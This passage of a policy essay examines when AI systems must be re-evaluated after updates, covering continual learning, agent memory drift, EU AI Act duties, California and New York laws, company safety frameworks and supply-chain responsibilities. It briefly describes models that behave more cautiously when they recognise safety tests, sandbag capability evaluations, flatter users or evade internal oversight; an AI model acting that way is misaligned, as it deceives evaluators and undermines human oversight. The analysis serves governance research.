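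- CodeBot learns about software vulnerabilities from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons, and becomes better at exploiting them.
- Users who object to a refusal usually turn out to have a legitimate need, so CodeBot learns to give in more easily.
- CodeBot may come to recognise the formal, systematic style of safety tests and behave more cautiously during them.

The evaluators' report no longer describes CodeBot, even though no one has attacked it or decided to release a new version. The same weights hold a model's safety training and its other abilities, so new learning can overwrite the safety training too. Undoing this is hard because nobody knows how to reliably remove one lesson from a model's weights.

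The essay proposes several remedies. Regulators could set a drift limit, a maximum distance between the current system and the one that evaluators tested, and require a new evaluation of any system that exceeds it. Developers could keep detailed logs of what a system has learned, or build it with a fixed part for safety behaviour and a separate part that learns. Regulators could also replace one-off approval with continuous certification. The essay concedes that none of these remedies is fully developed.

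Drift limits are the closest to existing practice, since an advance change plan already contains them. Suppose CodeBot refuses 98% of a fixed set of malware requests when evaluators approve it, and the plan requires a new evaluation if the figure falls below 95%. If the refusal rate drops by a tenth of a percentage point each week, it reaches the limit in 30 weeks. This limit would detect CodeBot's growing tendency to comply with malware requests but not its growing skill at exploiting vulnerabilities, because a model can become more dangerous without refusing less often. The plan would need a limit for each kind of change that matters, and someone would have to think of them all in advance.

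Another risk raised in the essay is that CodeBot might learn from the tests themselves. A developer could reduce this risk fairly simply by copying the current weights, testing the copy and then deleting it. The developer could go further and let only a private copy learn, then release it every week or month if it passes the tests. That would turn continual learning back into ordinary updates, but users would have to wait for any benefit.

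The most widely used models do not seem to learn this way yet. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative itself said in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models, the most capable ones, and might be some way off. Events since then mostly fit that view. In September OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra because it was a separate version that users did not yet have. Chauvin and colleagues' most sensitive monitoring also found lasting changes in only a small share of commercial services, whereas constant learning from users should have produced such changes in far more of them. This evidence is indirect, and smaller specialised systems may behave differently, but most changes to the weights of large models still seem to arrive as releases that someone could test.

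### Agents with memory and tools

An agent's behaviour can drift even when its weights stay fixed. *AI Agents Under EU Law* classes a recruitment agent as high-risk if it screens CVs, ranks candidates, books interviews and drafts rejections. Suppose B turns its tool into such an agent and lets it keep notes. D's recruiters often turn down applicants with a long commute, so the agent records that D prefers people who live nearby. A few months later, it ranks applicants from poorer districts lower, even though A's model and B's instructions have not changed.

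The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative distinguishes memory from continual learning because a company can delete a harmful note from memory. This helps, but someone has to find the note first. The distinction matters less in law, because the AI Act's definition of an AI system mentions "adaptiveness after deployment" and *AI Agents Under EU Law* counts stored memory as a form of it.

Each customer's agent also builds up different notes. If B has 500 customers, it soon has 500 agents that behave differently, and B's test of a fresh copy shows little about any of them. Changes in the data behind an agent's tools are another source of drift.

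B could still bring its agent within the exemption for foreseen changes. It could restrict what the agent may store, record every note and tool result, and regularly run its 10,000 applications with each customer's current memory in place. For any decision, B could then reconstruct what the agent knew and show whether its behaviour had stayed within the limits, which it could not show without such records. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. This conclusion does not rule out an agent whose changes its provider can trace.

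The paper recommends that providers begin with a complete inventory of what an agent does in the outside world, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. With an inventory, B would know where drift might start but would still have to measure it. In early 2026 providers had no official guidance on agents.

### Products without a fixed purpose

B's tool has one job, so it is possible to tell when someone uses it for another, but a general-purpose model has no such job. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht argues that product regulation is therefore the wrong approach for advanced AI. The abilities that make a model a good tutor for children also make it useful to criminals, and nobody can remove one use and keep the other. Under product rules, regulators judge each harm separately and give no credit for benefits elsewhere. Leicht expects every affected field to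 add its own restrictions as AI spreads. He also thinks product rules miss harms that no single release causes, such as those people attribute to smartphones and social media together. He would rather regulate the companies that build AI and the control of data and computing power, and he accepts that some preventable harms would follow.

The argument is persuasive for A's model but much less so for B's tool. B chose to sell a product that ranks job applicants, and the usefulness of A's model to schoolchildren doesn't excuse B if that product ranks women unfairly. Regulating A also wouldn't fix B's cut-off or instructions.

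General assistants fall between the two. Schnurr imagines a company that gives one to all its employees. HR staff use it to summarise CVs, and some then ask it to compare candidates. Nobody decided to buy a hiring tool, and there is no first assessment to measure the change against. If the law counts this as a new high-risk purpose, many ordinary employers will become providers with full legal duties. If it doesn't, software will influence who gets a job without any of the checks that B's tool must pass. An agent could make this worse by taking on such a task unprompted as part of a larger job.

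The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines make providers responsible for describing a "clear and unambiguous" intended purpose, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. Ferrario similarly calls for statements of purpose that someone can test. "Ranks outside applicants for bookkeeping jobs from CVs in English" would meet that standard, while "Supports recruitment" would not. An inspector could see at once that D's promotions fall outside the first statement. But a provider can't write so precise a statement for a model that is sold as able to do almost anything. To decide whether such a model has changed enough to need a new assessment, a regulator has to measure something else, such as what the model can do or how much computing power went into the change.

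## When a general-purpose model must be assessed again

Regulators and developers currently use five signs that it is time to assess a general-purpose model again:

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | Small updates that add up | Harm between two dates |
| Added computing power | Long training runs, even before anyone has tested the result | Changes to instructions, filters and tools |
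| Measured gain in capability | A jump in skill, whatever caused it | Skills that nobody tests, and changes in behaviour that leave skills alone |
| New evidence of risk | New attacks and flawed tests, even if the model hasn't changed | Problems that nobody has noticed |
| New or "substantially modified" release | Launches | Changes that the developer regards as minor |

A developer can calculate added computing power before training starts, without anyone having to agree on a test. But added computing power is a poor guide to changes after launch. The updates behind GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's praise of Hitler needed comparatively little extra computing or none, and a model can become more capable without any training if its developer lets it reason for longer before it answers. A trigger based on measured capability could catch that kind of gain, but it would have missed GPT-4o's flattery,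 because OpenAI's tests of the model's skills looked good in April 2025.

### The EU code of practice

Under the AI Act, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risk. They can show how they do so by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A developer that signs the code must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The developer must always consider four risks: large cyberattacks, loss of human control, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

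The developer carries out a full assessment before the model goes on the market. After that it runs lighter tests, which can be automated, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in advance. These could be dates, amounts of training, wider access for users or new tools. It must repeat the full assessment and update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for the model's safety. The Code lists examples of such grounds:

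- Further post-training, new tools or more computing power per answer have materially changed what the model can do or tends to do.
- People use the model in materially different ways or build it into different systems.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- Better test methods have appeared, or the old tests turn out not to reflect real use.

If a new assessment is needed because the developer deliberately changed the model, the developer must finish it before releasing the change. In other cases, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish it.

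A developer must also send the AI Office an updated report for its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month.

Google's API traffic has been doubling about every five and a half months, so a six-month-old report would describe a service with less than half of today's traffic. The Code lists the number of users as a source of systemic risk. Yet a model that stays the same while its use doubles is exempt from the six-monthly report, and the developer has to update the report only if it decides that the growth undermines its safety case. The six-monthly rule covers only a company's most capable models, so older ones can also become exempt, however many customers still depend on them.

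Developers can also skip much of the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To use this exemption, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no difference in design, tools or safeguards that would make it materially more dangerous. The new model must also score no higher on quick tests of the relevant abilities, apart from minor gains that don't affect the risk. A model that qualifies for every systemic risk doesn't need a six-monthly report or outside evaluators.

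The reference model must have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The second option is a weakness because it lets a developer compare new models with one that nobody has assessed to the Code's standard. The developer must at least have no other reason to think that the older model's risks are unacceptable. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

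### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) mainly uses releases as its trigger. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". For most developers, the report covers basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

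The law does not define "substantially modified". A large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides what counts, and can face penalties for breaking its own rules. This has some value because anyone can compare companies' definitions, but a company with a narrow definition can obey the law and report very little. Anthropic supports updating safety documents when a developer substantially modifies a model, and also wants the standards to stay flexible and "lightweight".

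The law covers frontier models, which it defines as those that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. A model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations is outside the law, but a further 2 × 10²⁵ operations of fine-tuning would bring it in. Giving a model new instructions or tools does not add to the total. A highly capable model can also stay below the threshold if developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definition.

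New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same words as the California law and also lets the developer decide what "substantially modified" means. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks, a phrase the California law lacks. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

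Both laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving mass-casualty weapons, serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model that escapes control. A developer could change a model so that it flatters hundreds of millions of people without having to mention the change in these risk summaries.

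*Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices, and public bodies check the companies' claims. The paper raises the open question of how detailed the companies' frameworks should be. That detail matters more for reassessment than anything in the statute, because only the frameworks define what triggers a reassessment.

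### What companies have promised

Anthropic used to tie reassessment to the size of a change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment when a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last model to receive one, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute includes gains in efficiency as well as extra hardware.

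In early 2026 the company rebuilt the policy around regular reports. It committed to publishing a Risk Report on its public models every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps these reports and includes rules for external review. Regular reports are better than the old rule at catching changes that involve little training, as long as the people writing them look for such changes. However, a change made the day after one report may not be covered until the next, months later.

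The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers new frontier models and incremental updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. It also covers changes in how OpenAI offers a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if the existing safety reports no longer reasonably apply as a result. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. In 2025 the company dropped both figures and said it would regularly evaluate its most powerful models, along with any that showed an exceptional jump in capability.

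These documents change often. Anthropic issued version 3.1 of its policy in April 2026, partly to clarify its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and the policy had reached version 3.4 by July.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices in the group would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. The scores measure written commitments, and companies may do more or less than they promise. Anthropic's score predates its new policy.

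Vague wording is a particular problem for reassessment. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often don't make clear who decides. Several judge their own risks relative to what competitors have released. An outsider can easily check whether a company published a report within six months, but would struggle to check whether it reassessed a model "as appropriate". Google DeepMind therefore made its promise harder to enforce when it replaced fixed figures with "regularly", even if its staff now test more often.

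### Two proposals for sorting updates

In *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, The Future Society proposes matching the amount of review to the type of update. It calls for a comprehensive risk assessment when an update expands a model's capabilities, adds features or brings the model to a new platform. One of its examples is an update that let Claude 3.5 Sonnet write longer answers. Minor performance improvements and updates to developer tools would need a simplified assessment or none. Policymakers would encourage safety improvements, and developers would document every change in a standard format and monitor how updates affect the model's behaviour.

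This would be easy to apply because staff know what kind of update they are planning, but they know only what they intend it to do. For example, OpenAI could reasonably have classed the April 2025 update to GPT-4o as a minor improvement to the model's personality, yet The Future Society uses that update to explain why oversight is necessary.

The top category is also very large. In The Future Society's sample, about 87 updates (61%) from five developers over 16 months could have increased systemic risk, or roughly one per developer per month. The EU Code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most tests, which is also about a month. If each of these updates required a full assessment, each developer would, on average, have had one under way almost all the time. A rule this demanding would pressure developers to describe updates as minor.

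Abraham and Bucknall start from measured behaviour instead, and attach a different duty to each of three triggers:

- **Capability.** A model's score on a set of tests moves past a limit, its refusals on a fixed set of safety questions change significantly, or it gains a dangerous ability it did not have before. The developer must carry out a full new evaluation.
- **Drift.** The model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move too far from its earlier ones. To measure this, a tester can convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compare the old and new lists. The developer must update its documentation.
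- **Component.** The developer changes the system prompt, a filter, a data source, the routing, the tools, the computing power per answer or the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. It must record the change in a disclosure log within a fixed time, whatever the effect.

Abraham and Bucknall do not specify the limits or which behaviours matter. Their list of components also omits the model's weights. A developer that retrained a model slightly, without crossing either of the other limits, would therefore have nothing to log, even though it would have to log a punctuation change in the system prompt. Adding weights to the list would fix this.

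### One new line of instructions

Suppose developer A adds a line to its public assistant's system prompt telling it to match each user's tone. A similar line contributed to Grok's hateful replies in July 2025. The assistant's weights, filters, model name and scores on capability tests stay the same. But it now refuses 91% of a fixed set of 1,000 requests for hateful or dangerous content, down from 96% before the change.

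| Scheme | Would it catch the change? |
|---|---|
| Computing power | No, because there is no training |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Probably not, unless A's own definition of "substantially modified" covers instructions |
| EU Code, grounds for an update | Only if A tests for the fall and decides that it undermines the safety case |
| EU Code, six-monthly report | Possibly, up to six months later |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Possibly, at the next report, if the authors think it affects the risks they cover |
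| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Only if the change makes the existing safety reports inapplicable |
| The Future Society | Probably as a minor update, with little or no assessment |
| Abraham and Bucknall, capability | Yes, if the limit on changes in refusals is below five points |
| Abraham and Bucknall, drift | Probably, since the tone of many answers would change |
| Abraham and Bucknall, component | Yes, always |

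Only the component trigger is certain to work, and it produces just a log entry. Most of the other schemes depend on someone at A suspecting that a line about tone could affect safety. Nobody at xAI seems to have suspected this until the replies were public.

The triggers would work better in sequence. Every change of component would go into the log and start an automatic run of the fixed questions, which is quick enough to do for every edit. A large enough fall in the score would then start a full assessment. By the formula used earlier for comparing two versions, detecting a fall from 96% to 91% takes about 380 questions, a fall to 93% about 900, and a fall to 95% more than 6,700. With 1,000 questions, a limit of three points is therefore realistic, but a limit of one point would often miss real changes or raise false alarms.

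### Gaming, small steps and delay

Once a developer knows the reference questions, it can train its model to do well on them. The assistant might still refuse 96% of the fixed requests but only 85% of similar ones it has never seen. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the questions regularly or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them private, but they accept that neither will end the problem. New questions also make results harder to compare over time, because a lower score may only mean the questions are harder. The developer can solve this by keeping the old version and running it on the new questions too.

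Tests of dangerous skills create an incentive to score low, because a model with low scores may count as "similarly safe" under the EU Code and avoid further work. The Code requires evaluators to try hard to bring out a model's full abilities and to guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

A developer could also make many changes that each stay under a limit. As with the CV-screening tool, the remedy is to compare each version with the last one that had a full assessment. The EU Code seems to require something like this for similar models. A model that skipped parts of the full assessment can't normally become a reference model, so a developer can't gradually change the standard for comparison.

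The objection about delay is the most serious, because an evaluation that takes 20 business days could hold up the fix for a known attack by about a month. The EU Code mostly avoids this because a developer has to wait for a full assessment only if a change undermines the model's safety case, and a stricter filter usually strengthens that case. A fix that involves retraining is harder to judge, since it may make the model less cautious on another subject.

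The Future Society's lighter treatment of safety improvements makes sense for narrow fixes, but developers should not be able to avoid review by calling a large update a "safety improvement". A sensible rule would let developers release a narrow change to a filter at once, provided they recorded it in the log and tested it within a few days. Any update that also adds abilities would go through the ordinary process.

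### Stricter launches

Developers now hold back models that they might once have released. OpenAI launched a version of GPT-4o that flattered users in April 2025, but it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos 5.

This is reasonably good evidence that launch decisions have become stricter, though it comes from two companies and a handful of models. Part of the change may be due to more dangerous models, which a company would restrict more often even if its standard stayed the same. The suspension of Fable 5 is weaker evidence about Anthropic's own checks, because it followed export controls imposed by the US government.

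A launch is easy to control because it has a date, a name and a manager who must approve it. Laws can refer to it, and journalists notice if it doesn't happen. An edit to a filter or a system prompt has few of these features, and a company may make many edits between launches. Anthropic secretly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research in the same month that it carefully restricted Mythos 5. The classifier that Fable 5 gained in July would make it a "substantially modified" model under SB 53 only if Anthropic's own definition of that term included filters.

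SB 53 leaves another gap when a developer releases a model to selected partners before the public. Under the law, a developer deploys a model by making it available to any third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or test the model. The transparency report is therefore due when the partners get access. If the developer later opens the same model to the public without modifying it, the law, read literally, requires no new report, even if the number of users rises from a few hundred to many millions. The EU Code handles this better because a material change in a model's use can be a reason for a new assessment, and developers can make wider access a trigger for lighter tests.

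### Models used only inside the company

A model can do harm even if its developer never releases it. Employees may let it write the company's code, run experiments or work with access to internal systems, where it could do serious damage if it acted without permission. OpenAI, for example, could cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and still use the model in its own research.

A trigger based on release cannot cover a model that has not been released, so California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have separate rules for internal use. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also review their assessments and safeguards before using a frontier model extensively inside the company. Under SB 53, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a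 summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Under the RAISE Act, they must send it to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services every three months, unless that office agrees to another schedule.

These summaries are confidential and cover only the assessments that a developer has made. A company that trained a new internal version every week would have about 13 versions between two summaries, and neither law specifies which it must assess. The two offices could learn a lot by asking each company how many versions its summary covers.

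Under the EU Code, developers run the lighter tests throughout a model's life, including before release, but the Model Report is not due until the model goes on the market. Each report must also outline how the developer intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ, which gives the AI Office some warning of changes. For unreleased models, developers must keep a register of every device that stores the weights, limit how many people have direct access, and protect against theft or sabotage, including by the model itself.

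Some companies have gone further voluntarily. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers agents that the company uses only internally if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews, which examine a structured argument that a system is safe enough, to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Outsiders cannot check either promise. The cheap tests that can reveal an unannounced change in a commercial service all work by sending questions to the model, and only employees can do that with an internal one.

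## Who must do what when several companies supply one AI system

The developer of a model can change it for every customer at once but seldom knows what each customer uses it for. Companies that know how the model is used can't inspect it or stop the developer from changing it. Lawmakers have responded by giving each company its own duties and requiring suppliers to share some of what they know.

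### What each company knows and controls

Suppose the four companies behind the CV-screening tool have made these promises to each other:

| Company | Knows | Controls | Has promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (developer) | How it trained and tested the model, and when the next version is due | The weights and the retirement date | To C: to supply the model |
| C (host) | Which version answered each request | Servers, routing and filters | To B: access to the model, and notice before retiring it |
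| B (builder) | What the tool is for and how it scored on past applications | The tool's instructions and cut-off | To C: to obey the usage rules. To D: a tool that ranks job applicants |
| D (employer) | Its jobs, its applicants and whom it interviewed | Whether to use the tool and who checks its rankings | To B: to follow the instructions |

In March, A retrains the model to make it better at coding, and the new version happens to give lower scores to CVs with gaps. A has no reason to test the model on CVs. C has a record of the switch but doesn't know what the scores should be. B could find the problem by rerunning its 10,000 past applications, but nobody has told B about the new version. By summer, D may notice that it is interviewing fewer women, and may put this down to who applied. Finding the cause would require A's release date, C's records, B's scores and D's interview lists, and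 none of the promises in the table requires anyone to share these.

The idea of an accountability horizon comes from a 2023 paper on this problem by Cobbe, Veale and Singh. Suppliers can't see far along the chain either. CERRE points out that an AI agent may call an outside search service while working, and the company behind that service may never learn that its service has become part of a hiring tool.

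A company that notices a problem may also be unable to fix it. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) warned that small firms selling directly to customers may lack the power, access or skill to deal with every risk. These firms need a way to pass problems back up the supply chain to whoever can fix them.

### Duties under the AI Act

B sells the hiring tool under its own name, so B is the provider and has most of the duties for high-risk systems. D's duties are lighter. According to *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026), D must follow B's instructions, make sure people oversee the tool, monitor how it performs and keep its logs for at least six months.

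D can also become a provider. Under Article 25, which the European Commission publishes with the July 2026 amendments, this happens if D does any of the following:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system. (A contract can still leave the duties with someone else.)
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

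The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system but must help the new provider comply. Under the amended article, this help includes adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing.

However, the original provider owes no such help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Developers of general assistants have another reason to write such an exclusion. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, an assistant itself counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful without ruling out high-risk uses, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

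Suppose A's terms for its public assistant forbid using it for hiring decisions, and D's HR staff use it to rank applicants anyway. D becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and A owes D nothing. A's terms have therefore moved nearly all the legal responsibility to D, the company least able to meet it. D would have to show that the system meets the Act's requirements without documentation from A or any special access to test it. In practice D would have to stop. That may be the right result, but it depends on D's managers knowing what their staff are doing.

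A has separate duties as the developer of a general-purpose model. It must keep documentation up to date for companies that build on the model, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply. B can therefore ask for A's documentation now, although most of the high-risk rules for its own tool don't apply until December 2027. A's duties still apply when it sells the model through C, because offering a model through a cloud service counts as placing it on the market.

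The Act requires much less of C. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, describe cloud and model platforms as influential intermediaries that the Act barely addresses. This omission is serious because C's records may be the only evidence of which version scored a particular applicant.

### Passing information along the chain

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs in order to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

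It is unclear which suppliers this covers. A literal reading would require B to have an agreement with A as well as with C, although B has never dealt with A. If B has five direct suppliers and each of them has five of its own, B would need 30 agreements, some with companies it can't identify. CERRE would instead have B make agreements only with its five direct suppliers, who would get what they need from their own suppliers.

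This is more practical, but information can get lost at each step. C has little reason to press A for bias tests on behalf of one small customer. CERRE acknowledges that Article 25(4) is largely silent about what A would owe C, and asks for guidance. Until that exists, B's access to A's knowledge depends on how well C has negotiated. (Microsoft, which supported CERRE's work on this, hosts other companies' models and so is often in C's position.)

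CERRE would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they knew about such a use and accepted it. If C advertised its service to recruitment firms, a ban on hiring tools deep in its terms would not release C from responsibility. That limit would be useful for A's public assistant too.

CERRE suggests that suppliers tell builders about changes and newly found risks without being asked, because B can't ask about an update it has never heard of. When B is investigating a complaint, it knows what information it needs and should be able to request it. Logs are particularly difficult because the Act requires B to keep the logs under its control, but C usually holds the records of what happened inside the model service.

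Suppliers can reasonably refuse to reveal source code or unfixed security flaws to every customer. CERRE proposes that they could instead show sensitive material to a regulator or a trusted third party. B would then know that someone competent had checked the model, without seeing the details. Article 25(4) as written provides for neither option, though contracts could arrange for a third party to do the check.

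### When a modifier becomes a model provider

B might also train A's model further on its own data. The Act does not specify when this makes B the provider of a new general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not legally binding, look for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, they use computing power:

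computing power used for the modification > ⅓ × computing power used to train the original model

Suppose A trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, using 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold is 10²⁵ operations. B fine-tunes the model on 100,000 old CVs of about 1,000 tokens each, or 100 million tokens. For a given model, the number of operations is roughly proportional to the amount of training text, so B uses about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. B would have to train on about 5 billion CVs to reach it.

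If B can't find out or estimate how much computing power A used, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. With a large enough model, a company that modified it using 5 × 10²⁴ operations would therefore become a provider if A kept secret how much computing power it had used, but not if A disclosed it.

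A company whose changes to a model reach the threshold has to document only those changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the company must notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes the rule as mainly for the future.

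How to count repeated modifications is also uncertain. Four rounds of training, each using 10% of the original computing power, add up to 40%, but Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines don't specify whether to add them together. It advises companies to keep a running total.

The main objection is that a modification can change a model's behaviour greatly with very little computing power. Customising a model can weaken its safeguards even when nobody intends it. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg give the example of a model trained on human feedback that gives harmful advice to suicidal users because the feedback did not cover psychological warning signs. Measuring the computing power used would not detect that omission.

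They propose keeping the threshold and adding a second test, based on whether the modification creates a new risk or worsens an existing one. To find such risks, a company would use failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by how severe, likely and hard to detect they are. B's training on old hiring decisions would score badly on all three, because unfair rejections are serious, old decisions often contain bias, and rejected applicants seldom see their scores.

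A computing threshold is much easier to apply than a judgement about risk, and a small firm needs to know its obligations before it starts. The threshold also matters less for B, because B already provides a high-risk system and must test its tool however little training it does. The gap is larger for products outside the high-risk list, such as a chatbot for lonely people, and for anyone who removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result. The European Commission's guidelines allow it to treat such a case as a significant change in systemic risk, since the threshold is only indicative. But the Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original computing power, which suggests that the Commission doesn't expect to do so often.

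Below the threshold, it is unclear who must keep the model's documentation accurate. Orrick reads the guidelines as leaving this with A, even for changes that B made. The Act doesn't require B to tell A about those changes, so on this reading A can be responsible for documenting a version of its model that it has never seen.

### Finding out whose change caused a fault

Hacker and Holweg propose dividing the testing between the two companies. Company A would test the original model on standard benchmarks, and company B would test its modified version in the setting where people will use it. If A also keeps a copy of the original, someone can later repeat a harmful request on both versions. If only the modified version gives a harmful response, B's changes probably caused it.

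This is a good way to start an investigation, but the result can mislead. Suppose A's model refuses to infer an applicant's health from a CV, but stops refusing after B's harmless-looking training. The comparison would suggest that B was at fault. But if A's safeguard was so fragile that almost any training removed it, A knew more about that weakness than B did and could have warned its customers. A fairer comparison would include a third version trained on unrelated, harmless text. If that version also stopped refusing, the weakness was in the original model.

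The method also works only if the original version is still available. A may retire a hosted model within a year, so B should ask for the right to have old versions rerun after that. A could rerun them on a few servers without keeping the old service open to everyone.

### How a rule for one company affects another

A duty on one company can also change what another does. Jon Kleinberg, Hoda Heidari and a co-author studied this with a mathematical model in which one company develops an AI model and another adapts it for a particular market. Each company chooses how much to invest in safety and performance, and a regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both. *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, an article by the co-author in Fast Company Middle East, explains the results.

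A weak rule that applies only to the downstream firm can make the product less safe than no rule at all. "Weak" here means that the minimum is no higher than the level the companies would have reached anyway. Some invented numbers show how this can happen:

| | A's contribution | B's contribution | Safety of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| B must make sure the product reaches 8 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

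Without a rule, A invests 6 because if its model were worse, B would not make up the difference and both companies would lose customers. Once the law requires B to bring the product up to 8, A can invest less and leave B to fill the gap. B obeys the law and works harder than before, but the product is worse than it was without the rule.

In some of the cases studied, well-chosen minimum requirements for both companies made the product safer, improved its performance and increased both companies' earnings, because each could invest knowing that the other had to invest too.

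These results show that the effect can happen, but not how often. The mathematical model has one developer and one downstream firm, while A may have thousands of customers. If only one hiring firm faces a new rule, A is unlikely to spend less on safety, since its other customers would notice the decline. The danger is greater if similar rules cover most of A's customers. The effect also depends on B being able to replace A's work. B can add a filter or a human reviewer, but it cannot repair A's weights.

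The AI Act puts duties on both the model's developer and the downstream company, unlike the downstream-only rule that backfires. For general-purpose models without systemic risk, though, the developer's duties are mostly about documentation and copyright, so it can meet them while leaving most of the safety work to its customers.

### What contracts provide

A company that can't inspect a supplier's product usually relies on a contract. The best evidence of how this works with AI comes from a Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey of British financial firms. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that 77% of respondents had deep knowledge of the AI systems they developed themselves, but only 24% had deep knowledge of systems from outside suppliers. For suppliers' systems, 81% relied on the suppliers' assurances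 and contracts. More than half had difficulty applying their usual rules for managing risky models to a supplier's model.

Many of these firms are used to being closely supervised, and the larger ones have specialist lawyers and risk staff. An employer like D, which buys one hiring tool through a web page, probably knows less and has less power to negotiate.

Facchini found that public terms did not promise notice of changes, and for B this is the most important gap. When A retires a model, B's requests fail and B has to act, but B may not notice a change made under the same model name. B should ask for notice of changes to filters, routing and hidden instructions as well as weights. C could still make an urgent security fix at once, as long as it told B the same day.

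**Retirement.** A notice period gets shorter as it passes down the chain. Suppose A gives C 90 days' notice, and C takes 30 days to choose a replacement and tell its customers, which leaves B 60 days. If B needs 45 days to adjust and test the tool, D gets 15 days to try the new version before the old one is retired. If A had given only 60 days, B would have had 30, and would have had to choose between selling an untested tool and switching it off. Before B agrees to a notice period, it should therefore work out how long its testing takes.

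An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. Orrick advises model developers to get one from customers who modify their models, covering any fine the developer receives because of the customer's breach. It also recommends a duty to report modifications, a right to audit the customer and limits on what the customer may change. A has a fair reason to want these terms, since it may have to document changes that it didn't make. But the company that gives an indemnity can only pay what it can afford. If B has €1 million and A is fined €10 million because of B, B can cover at most a tenth of the fine. An indemnity also doesn't correct the tool, and the rejected applicants aren't parties to it.

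A developer that publishes its weights can impose fewer such terms. To qualify for the Act's open-source exemptions, it must let people use, modify and share the model freely, apart from reasonable restrictions on dangerous uses. It can't require everyone who downloads the model to report their changes and submit to audits.

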